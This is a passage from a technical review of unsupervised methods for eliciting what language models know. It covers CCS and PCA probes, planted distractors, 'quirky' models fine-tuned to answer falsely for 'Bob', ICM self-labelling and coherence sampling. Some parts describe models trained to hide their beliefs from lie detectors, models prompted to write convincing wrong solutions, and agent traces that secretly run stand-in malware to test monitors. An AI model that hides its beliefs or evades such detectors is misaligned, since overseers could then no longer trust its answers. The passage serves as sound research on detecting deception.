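- Believers in a popular doctrine produced 10%. The doctrine is wrong on every question, and they give its answer 99% of the time.
- The remaining 1% consists of lists of answers that have nothing to do with the questions. The share of "yes" in such a list is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

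If half the correct answers are "yes" and the model has learned this mixture perfectly, the description lengths are as follows.

| Number of questions | True answers | The doctrine's answers | "Yes" to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 bits | 3.5 bits | 10.1 bits |
| 30 | 4.7 bits | 3.8 bits | 11.6 bits |
| 100 | 15.4 bits | 4.8 bits | 13.3 bits |

The model would give the correct answer a probability of about 81% if asked any one of these questions separately. But with 30 questions, the doctrine is the most coherent set of answers, and with 100, even answering "yes" to every question is more coherent than answering correctly.

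This happens because rarity adds a fixed number of bits, while disagreement among writers adds bits for every question. Believers write only a tenth of the text, which adds 3.3 bits to the doctrine's total however long the list of questions is. Each question then adds 0.01 bits for the doctrine and 0.15 for the truth, because believers agree with each other more closely than careful writers do. Real training text is a messier mixture, but the same trade-off should arise whenever a model can infer from earlier answers what kind of writer produced them.

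The trade-off can also favour the truth. With the figures exchanged, believers write 89% of the text but follow the doctrine only 90% of the time, while careful writers produce 10% and are right 99% of the time. The model would get every question wrong if it answered each separately, but on a list of 30 questions the true answers would be the most coherent set. This is the best case for coherence, because it recovers a truth that most of the training text gets wrong.

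Coherence can therefore still identify the truth when errors are common. It fails when the people who make the errors agree with each other more closely than accurate sources do, as might happen if they all repeat one book. Krestnikov's toy models fit this pattern, since they preferred correct solutions to random errors but not to errors that all followed one false rule. Better reasoning could favor either truth or error. A stronger model might get better at detecting conflicts between a doctrine and the rest of its training data, which would lengthen the doctrine's description, but it might also get better at predicting what believers say, which would shorten it.

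Qiu and colleagues require only that the true answers have a shorter description than the average answer set drawn from the model, which can hold even if the model is not fully truthful. A method that only maximises coherence may still not select the true answers when this condition is met. In the original example with 100 questions, the true answers take 15.4 bits and an answer set drawn from the model takes about 44 bits on average, so the condition is easily met. The method still selects the doctrine, because its description is even shorter.

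Just two further questions with checked answers, one "yes" and one "no", would make the truth the most coherent set again, even with 100 questions, because believers had only a 1% chance of answering any given question correctly.

Qiu and colleagues also warn that questions concentrated on a narrow subject can easily outnumber the relevant examples in pretraining, and that the damage to accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. Checked answers would be most valuable on such subjects, but they may also be hardest to get.

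## Probing experiments with planted features

The theorems about CCS show that many features could give a probe a low loss, but not which one it will find in a real model. Researchers tested this mostly between 2022 and 2024, on models much weaker than today's. In the most informative tests, they *planted* a feature by adding something irrelevant to the text, then checked whether the probe found it instead of the truth.

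### CCS on ordinary datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and the endings of stories. They used about nine differently worded prompts for each dataset. They compared CCS with *zero-shot prompting*, which asks the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Models are often biased towards one answer, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time.

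| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

T5 alone accounts for almost two thirds of the average gain over zero-shot prompting. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. (The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.)

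Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result may not show that the probe read the truth behind a false answer.

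The logical conditions in the CCS loss seem to contribute little to these results. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair, and it averaged 70.1% accuracy, about a point below CCS. Scott Emmons drew attention to this in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it suggests most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

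Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the two methods are so similar. Suppose a direction gives the two texts in a pair the scores *x* and *y*, each of which averages zero after normalisation. The variance of *x* − *y* is then the average of

*x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*.

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, much like the confidence term in CCS. The last part adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs, much like the consistency term. PCA therefore optimizes for roughly the same thing as CCS, and both tend to find whichever feature differs most within pairs. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the kind of calculation PCA performs, and got accuracy similar to the original's.

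In one of their five experiments, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA. The two methods always agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Some of this extra agreement would occur if both methods did better on the same easy questions, but the result fits the other evidence.

### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which hides how much the result depends on the random seed.

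Their first experiment used film reviews from IMDb. Each review appeared in two texts, one calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

With the ordinary prompts, the label-free methods identified Chinchilla's representation of sentiment well. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means clustering instead separated the prompts containing "banana" from those containing "shed". The CCS runs varied, but a substantial number identified the extra word every time. A probe trained on correct answers still worked well, so the activations did contain the sentiment.

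Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so, as with the length of a question, a probe can get a low loss from it only by reading a combined feature. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models do represent such combinations. For example, it might have a direction with these values:

| Extra word | Text that says "positive" | Text that says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
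| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two texts in each pair now have opposite scores, and the order of the signs shows which word it is. CCS's normalisation does not remove this feature, because the "positive" and "negative" texts each already average zero across the dataset.

The probing methods did not always find the planted word. On DBpedia, a dataset where the task is to choose a passage's topic, Chinchilla represented the correct topic more prominently than the planted word. PCA and k-means then did well on the real task, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the planted word. The planted word also had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5.

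### What does Alice think?

Real datasets rarely have the word "banana" at the end of half their reviews, so Farquhar and colleagues next planted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. After each review, it gave her verdict, which the researchers had chosen at random, then asked for the model's. The label-free methods predicted Alice's verdict rather than the sentiment of the review. Results were similar for most models and datasets, although with the instruction-tuned T5 the effect was clear only when the prompt stated her opinion five times.

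These probes may have detected only whether Alice's verdict and the answer were the same word. The experiment shows that the probes did not detect the sentiment, but it is weaker evidence that they detected a belief.

A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion implicit. The prompt showed her labelling several passages by topic. She was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism and refused to say "company". Half of the test passages were about companies, and the researchers used only the other half to decide which way round to read each probe. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on the other passages. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and so did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

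Laurito and colleagues could not replicate this result on three smaller models. On Mistral 7B, none of the CCS probes followed Alice, but the model did, and its accuracy on company passages fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her refusal. The probes identified the right topic even when the model answered wrongly, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped CCS would do.

Laurito and colleagues think size is the most likely explanation, since a larger model may represent Alice's view more strongly. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve. But the models differ in other ways too, and Alice's view also had little effect in the instruction-tuned T5, which is larger than Mistral.

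### From planted features to natural ones

Planting a feature is a good way to test whether anything in a method favours truth, because the researcher knows exactly what changed. Adding two irrelevant words redirected the probes from sentiment to those words, even though the sentiment was still readable. The probes' earlier success on the same reviews must therefore have depended on sentiment being the most prominent difference within pairs.

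The banana-and-shed experiment gives little evidence about how often real data contain such a feature, because the planted feature is about as easy to find as a feature could be. It has two values, splits the data evenly, has nothing to do with the answer, and sits at the end of the text, where the probe reads the activations. In the ten original datasets, the right answer was usually prominent enough for CCS to find. But researchers had built most of those datasets to test one clear distinction, so the results may overstate how well CCS works.

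Experiments without planted features are a better guide. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One only asked whether an answer was true. Another first told the model to take the question literally and avoid myths, and the last attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did worse with the plain prompt, but the T5 models showed no clear pattern.

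Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and repeated the test on another dataset, CommonClaim. On Mistral 7B, CCS scored 66% with the plain wording, 73% with the literal instructions and 76% with the professor. A probe trained on correct answers scored 81% with all three. The activations evidently contained the answers each time, but the wording affected how easily a label-free method could find them. Someone without labels would not know which wording gave the most accurate results.

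*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that normalisation also removes part of the difference between true and false texts when the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers are unequal. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, which requires knowing the answers. Suppose true texts score +1 and false texts −1 along some direction, and 90% of the questions have the answer "yes". The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. Subtracting these averages leaves the two texts for a typical "yes" question at 0.2 and −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4, and a little noise can reverse it. If every answer is "yes", the gap disappears.

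In the post's tests, CCS tolerated moderate imbalance, but its accuracy dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDb and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The answers to some of the questions people most want to ask are very imbalanced. For example, the answer to whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic is hopefully almost always "no".

### Twenty probes for one distinction

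*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared the CCS probe with untrained probes that had random weights. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. They can beat 50% because the evaluation tries both ways of matching a probe's outputs to true and false and keeps the more accurate one, so 50% is clearly the wrong baseline. Collin Burns fairly replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

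Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs, and that combinations of them are often good candidates too, so choosing among them would take at least 20 bits of information rather than the few Burns had expected.

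However, perpendicular probes can read the same distinction, just as a person who walks north-east moves both north and east. Roger's results suggest that something like this happened with his probes. When he removed the single direction that joins the average false text to the average true one, the accuracy of every method fell to about 50%. Burns replied that if the 20 probes sort statements into roughly the same two groups, it doesn't matter which one a researcher uses. The count of 20 is therefore weak evidence of how many *rival* features there are, such as the beliefs of different people.

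In Roger's tests on GPT-J, adding "That's right!" to the end of every text also made CCS much less accurate when it read the last layer, but did not affect a probe trained on correct answers. Reading the activations eight layers earlier improved its accuracy. A plausible reason is that the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which doesn't depend much on whether the answer was right after such a suffix.

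### Subtracting the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called *cluster normalisation*. It resembles conditioning on a cue in peer prediction, except that the researcher doesn't need to know the cue in advance.

The method first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. Truth should mostly cancel out, because one text is true and the other false, but a planted word remains because it is the same in both. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, ideally putting the "banana" pairs in one group and the "shed" pairs in another. Finally, the method normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each group. In the banana group, every "positive" text has the value +1 on the combined feature in the table above, so subtracting their average removes it.

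On Mistral 7B, the results were as follows.

| Planted feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The repair also helped on most of the other five models, but it made CCS worse on Phi-2 in the opinion experiment. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's stated opinion distracted CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral, most of the distracted probes scored near chance, and only a few predicted her opinion.

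Cluster normalisation made almost no difference to the effect of wording on CommonClaim. It also can't be expected to remove another person's beliefs, because such a belief cancels out in the average just as truth does, so the clustering cannot find it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. The method removes the distractions that are easiest to plant, but it leaves the ones that Farquhar and colleagues consider the most serious threat.

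### Statements with "not" in them

Probes trained on correct answers can also miss the truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* tested such probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on simple statements about other subjects classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. Adding a "not" to the facts lowered accuracy to between 37% and 41%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the probes mostly classified the statements as if the "not" were absent. Training the probes on the original facts and some labelled negations about companies as well raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

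Contrast pairs give CCS some protection, because a probe that ignored the difference between "Yes" and "No" would have a high loss. But the more flexible CCS probes in the same paper often just detected negation.

Later work suggests that the choice of layer explains part of the problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without negations. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, they did well in the middle layers, but their *AUROC* was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher. The LLaMA probes had read only layers near the end of the model.

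*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar for a method meant to find truth. Near-perfect accuracy on one kind of statement does not show that a probe detects truth, even when the probe was trained with labels.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

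In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted the distraction in the model instead of the text. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". For example, under Bob's rules, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, and a review counts as positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

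In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a case where people can check only easy answers and the model sometimes answers falsely. A probe that learned Bob's answers would have an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and the best they expected was 0.87. They report how much of this gap each method recovered.

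| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs with correct answers | 75% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The results in the first column are encouraging. The models still represented the correct answers when answering as Bob, and even the label-free methods partly recovered them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method that used labels recovered 89% of the gap.

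Label-free methods are meant for questions that nobody can answer, so the second column is more damaging. Training on every question made both methods much worse, perhaps because the name in the prompt became another prominent feature. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from doing without labels. The methods' advantage was that they rarely learned to predict the model's output instead of the truth, whereas some of the labelled probes did so in later layers.

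Mallen and colleagues also varied the phrasing of the questions, which is closer to natural data. With a single template, CCS recovered 67% of the gap on Mistral 7B. With ten or more templates mixed, it recovered none, while the best method trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52%. Ordinary variation in wording can thus disrupt CCS as much as a planted word, but a prompt that asks about truth can restore much of its performance.

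Lies may be harder to detect in models that have learned to lie in more general ways. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on four kinds of lie detector, not specifically label-free ones. When prompts told models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to hide their beliefs, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

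## Experiments in which a model labels its own data

Self-labelling can change a model, whereas a label-free probe only reads answers from it. Developers can fine-tune the model on the labels it produces, including the wrong ones. Most of the recent work builds on internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues.

### How ICM chooses labels

ICM works on a list of claims, each followed by "I think this Claim is" and a label, "True" or "False". A claim might be that a solution to a maths problem is correct, or that one response to a user is better than another. The pretrained model predicts a claim's label from a prompt that also contains other claims with their current labels as worked examples. This is *few-shot prompting*, or *many-shot* when there are many examples.

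The *mutual predictability* of a set of labels is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability that the model gives to a claim's label after reading all the other labeled claims. Labels that follow an idea the model understands score well, because the model can infer the idea from the other examples.

Labels that are all the same also score well. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and the model can predict each correct label with probability 90%. The correct labels then score 100 × ln 0.90 = −10.5. If every label is "True", the model will pick up the pattern and might predict each one with probability 99%, for a higher score of 100 × ln 0.99 = −1.0, even though half the labels are wrong.

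Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for contradictions. The full score is

*U* = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where *α* is normally 50. Suppose the 100 claims form 50 pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", of which exactly one is true. Labelling everything "True" then contradicts itself in every pair. Even so, the penalty is too small. The correct labels score about −527 and the uniform ones about −150 (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice). Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them as it goes:

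1. Give random labels to eight claims and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to claims with labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
4. If this contradicts another label, try every permitted combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the result if *U* has risen. If *U* has fallen by *d*, keep it anyway with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*).

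The last step comes from *simulated annealing*, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. The temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls slowly. The search accepts a drop of 5 in the score 61% of the time at the start and about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps.

Without the logical rules, ICM almost always gave everything the same label when it judged which response to a user was better, but rarely did so when it judged factual answers. This is probably because the model is less able to tell which response is better than which answer is correct, so the correct labels are harder to predict and constant labels can more easily score higher. The rules don't always prevent this. For maths, the only rule is that two different answers cannot both be true, so ICM could still label every solution false.

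Neither part of ICM's score refers to truth, but the words "True" and "False" in the prompt keep it from reversing the labels half the time. These words already mean something to the model, so it is unlikely to write "I think this Claim is False" after an obviously true claim. CCS lacks this information about which label is which. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, ICM's final accuracy fell only moderately.

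### Results close to those from correct labels

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label between 2,000 and 2,600 claims for each of three standard datasets, then fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on the labels. They used an 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model for the other two. The table gives accuracy on new claims, with a CCS probe for comparison.

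| Task | Labels supplied with the data | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca: is this response more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blogs: did a man write this post, rather than the other? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

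The CCS figures are generous, since they come from the best layer and the better of the two orientations.

On Alpaca, each supplied training label records one person's preference, and each test label records the majority view of four people. ICM's win there shows that it can predict common opinion better than a model trained on individual opinions, which is useful but isn't evidence about truth. The blog task is a better test of whether ICM can exceed human judgement, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the posts. Five people who tried it were right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM.

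ICM's mistakes are systematic. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the corrupted ones, probably because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. That helps when the understanding is roughly right, but when it is wrong, fine-tuning on such labels would presumably reinforce the error.

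Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Because long responses don't fit into one prompt, they used a faster version of ICM that repeatedly fine-tuned the model on most of the labels and had it relabel the rest. They used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's production reward model scored the resulting assistant about as high, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

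The trend for the reward models is less favourable to ICM. In an earlier version of the experiment, described by Anthropic, which used the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained with ICM beat the one trained with human supervision. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels gave better results on average. On the two hardest groups of test questions, most reward models scored near chance, but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%, so those labels evidently taught it something that its own labels did not.

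Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a task they designed to be impossible. They preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, as expected, because the model had no way of knowing about the preference. But it still returned a full set of labels, which presumably reflected some other idea of a good poem.

### Moral judgements and consensus

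*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions, for which it is debatable whether true answers exist. On each of four open models, ICM's labels matched crowdworkers' everyday moral judgements at least 81% of the time. On another benchmark, ICM raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 65% to 86% on commonsense moral questions, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. That benchmark excludes questions on which annotators disagreed, so "accuracy" means agreement with a consensus of English speakers in the US, Canada and Britain.

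The same researchers report that ICM reduced social bias. They tested models on 8,094 statements, each saying that a particular group has a particular human right, and counted a failure whenever a model did not affirm one. Failures fell from 12.0% for the pretrained models to 4.1% with ICM. However, "True" is the desired answer to every statement, so a drift towards answering "True" regardless of the statement would also lower the failure rate.

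### A simpler method does about as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its results (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). Their main alternative was *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of those labelled claims become the examples in a second round of prompts, and the answers from that round become the examples in a third. A version that enforces consistency also removes contradictions after each round by going by the model's most confident answer.

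The consistent version closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. With fine-tuning, it closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones, but ICM's search for it seems unnecessary. The search took hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

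Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the prompting gap, apparently largely because they show the model the format and the kind of question. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correct examples, so a method can do well there without finding any useful labels. GSM8K is more informative because the model reached at most about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones.

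These findings also make ICM's gain smaller than it first appeared. The original prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama more likely to predict a number and may have reduced its accuracy. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without any examples, while Wen and colleagues had found about 65%. The model was already much better than people at this task, and ICM added a few points.

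The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule they used relied on the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The model only had to decide whether all four were true or all four were false, which is easy for anyone who knows that London is a capital. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to compare methods, so their own TruthfulQA results share the flaw.

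They could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before ICM had finished 256 claims. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers reported similar trouble to them. Wen and colleagues had doubted their own results, and one of them had replicated the findings with different code on a different model, so the method can evidently work. But it may be fragile, and a user without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop it.

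More data did not help the simple label-free methods much either. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points, but the label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They think this is because a model learns new things from large training runs, while its own labels can only bring out what it already knows.

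### Sampling for coherence

ICM and bootstrapping choose between "True" and "False", but Qiu and colleagues had a model write its own answers, using the Gibbs sampling that accompanies their theory of coherence. The model was an instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters. In each of 40 rounds, it kept a random quarter of its answers to 100 GSM8K problems as examples and answered the remaining problems again.

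Average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On 200 problems not used in the sampling, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%, which is better evidence that the method works. The model's developer reports 44.4% on GSM8K with different prompts, so the sampling probably brought out an ability the model already had.

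In preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues let each round depend only on the latest answers, and some runs collapsed into a narrow range of bad answers. They fixed this by drawing about half of the new answers from the model as originally prompted, which kept later rounds from drifting too far.

Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues had no such tie. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and ran 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers changed little, but the scientific answers moved towards their style. The model came to describe photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". This is a good example of answers becoming more coherent without becoming better, although Qiu and colleagues say they picked the clearest of three set-ups.

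Coherence was more successful as a test for lies. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to small groups of related maths problems, and for "incorrect but convincing" ones. A small judge model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions gained more probability than the deceptive ones when the judge scored the solutions in a group together. Qiu and colleagues argue that a liar could only do well on this measure across many related questions by telling the truth. That seems too strong, since a false doctrine can also be consistent across many questions, and GPT-5 had not been trained to write lies that pass the test.

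### Adding something easier to find than the truth

Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the four datasets they took from Wen and colleagues suit label-free methods. The datasets have similar numbers of true and false claims, every claim has an answer, and nothing in the text stands out more than the answer does. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these properties. They tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA, and a probe trained with labels on the easy task of judging whether one number is larger than another. They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model.

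First, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, with a distraction added to one of the two at random.

- A note that "a professor said the answer is" the one in that solution cost most methods more than 10 percentage points.
- Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points.
- Rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

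Canavan and colleagues think this ranking reflects how prominent each feature is to the model. The professor may also be a special case, because professors are usually right about school maths. A model that relies on the professor's opinion is therefore using evidence, even though that evidence was worthless here. The punctuation and tense tests don't have this complication, and the methods mostly passed them.

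The tests on natural text are more worrying because nobody planted a misleading feature in it. On LIAR, the set of political claims described at the start, the prompt asked about factual correctness, but only combinations of several PCA probes produced labels that followed it rather than party leaning. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. No method avoided the wrong feature on both datasets.

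### Lopsided data and unanswerable questions

People who want to catch rare failures have many examples of normal behaviour and few or none of the failure. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands in which an AI agent either did its assigned task or secretly downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They trained the methods on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then tested whether the methods ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

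With 99% or 100% safe data, only the probe trained on number comparisons, not on this data, scored an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. An accidental clue in the data could inflate scores, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

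On maths data, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected. But when trained only on incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as with balanced data, even though normalisation should have removed most of the difference between true and false. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths scores. This share is close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that treats both kinds of claim alike. No label-free or easy-data method reached 60%, although some were good at the maths.

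A summary by the same team, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that some methods learned to separate maths from politics instead of true from false. It also reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up classing every politically liberal answer as correct. Overconfidence is unsurprising in CCS because its loss includes a term that rewards confidence.

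### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random or taken from the leading PCA directions, in the hope that at least one tracks truth. One version adds the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagree with the existing group on most examples. This can work if the distractions differ from probe to probe, but if most probes track party leaning, the group will too.

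The other remedy uses labels from an easy task. A developer can give more weight to probes that do well on number comparisons, or train a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Number comparisons have no party leaning, so detecting it doesn't help a probe on them. But the easy task provides little information about how the model represents political facts, and the probe trained only on number comparisons still followed party leaning on LIAR.

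Both remedies sometimes beat the older methods, but neither was reliable on all three challenges. The combined PCA probes worked on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments. Cluster normalisation had removed the effect of planted words in earlier tests, but it did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion.

### Where supervision still enters

In all of these methods, people still supply information about what the answers should be, even though none of the methods trains the model on correct answers to the questions it labels.

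The most obvious part comes from the prompt, which names the property the developer wants and the words for having or lacking it. For the computer commands, the prompt also listed warning signs of an attack. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people would still have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended.

The datasets also contain information from ground truth, since building a set in which every maths problem has one right and one wrong solution takes an answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues also filled each bootstrapped prompt with equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples. This prevents the examples from suggesting a constant answer, but it assumes that true and false cases are about equally common, which a user may not know and which would be a bad assumption for rare failures.

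Ground truth can also enter through tuning. Wen and colleagues avoided this by adjusting *α* only according to how fast the search ran. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer for their probes by how well CCS did on ordinary GSM8K. Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping early or raising the temperature if coherence starts to harm the answers, but this requires a way to measure the harm.

Finally, Canavan and colleagues chose the direction of each unsupervised probe by checking which way round scored better against the correct labels.

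Some of this help provides very little information. Choosing a probe's direction takes one bit, and choosing among a few dozen layers takes five or six. A user could get that much from a handful of questions with known answers. Balanced data and the TruthfulQA rule provide far more information. For a question with six answers, the rule reduces six unknown labels to one.

### Failures that nobody would see

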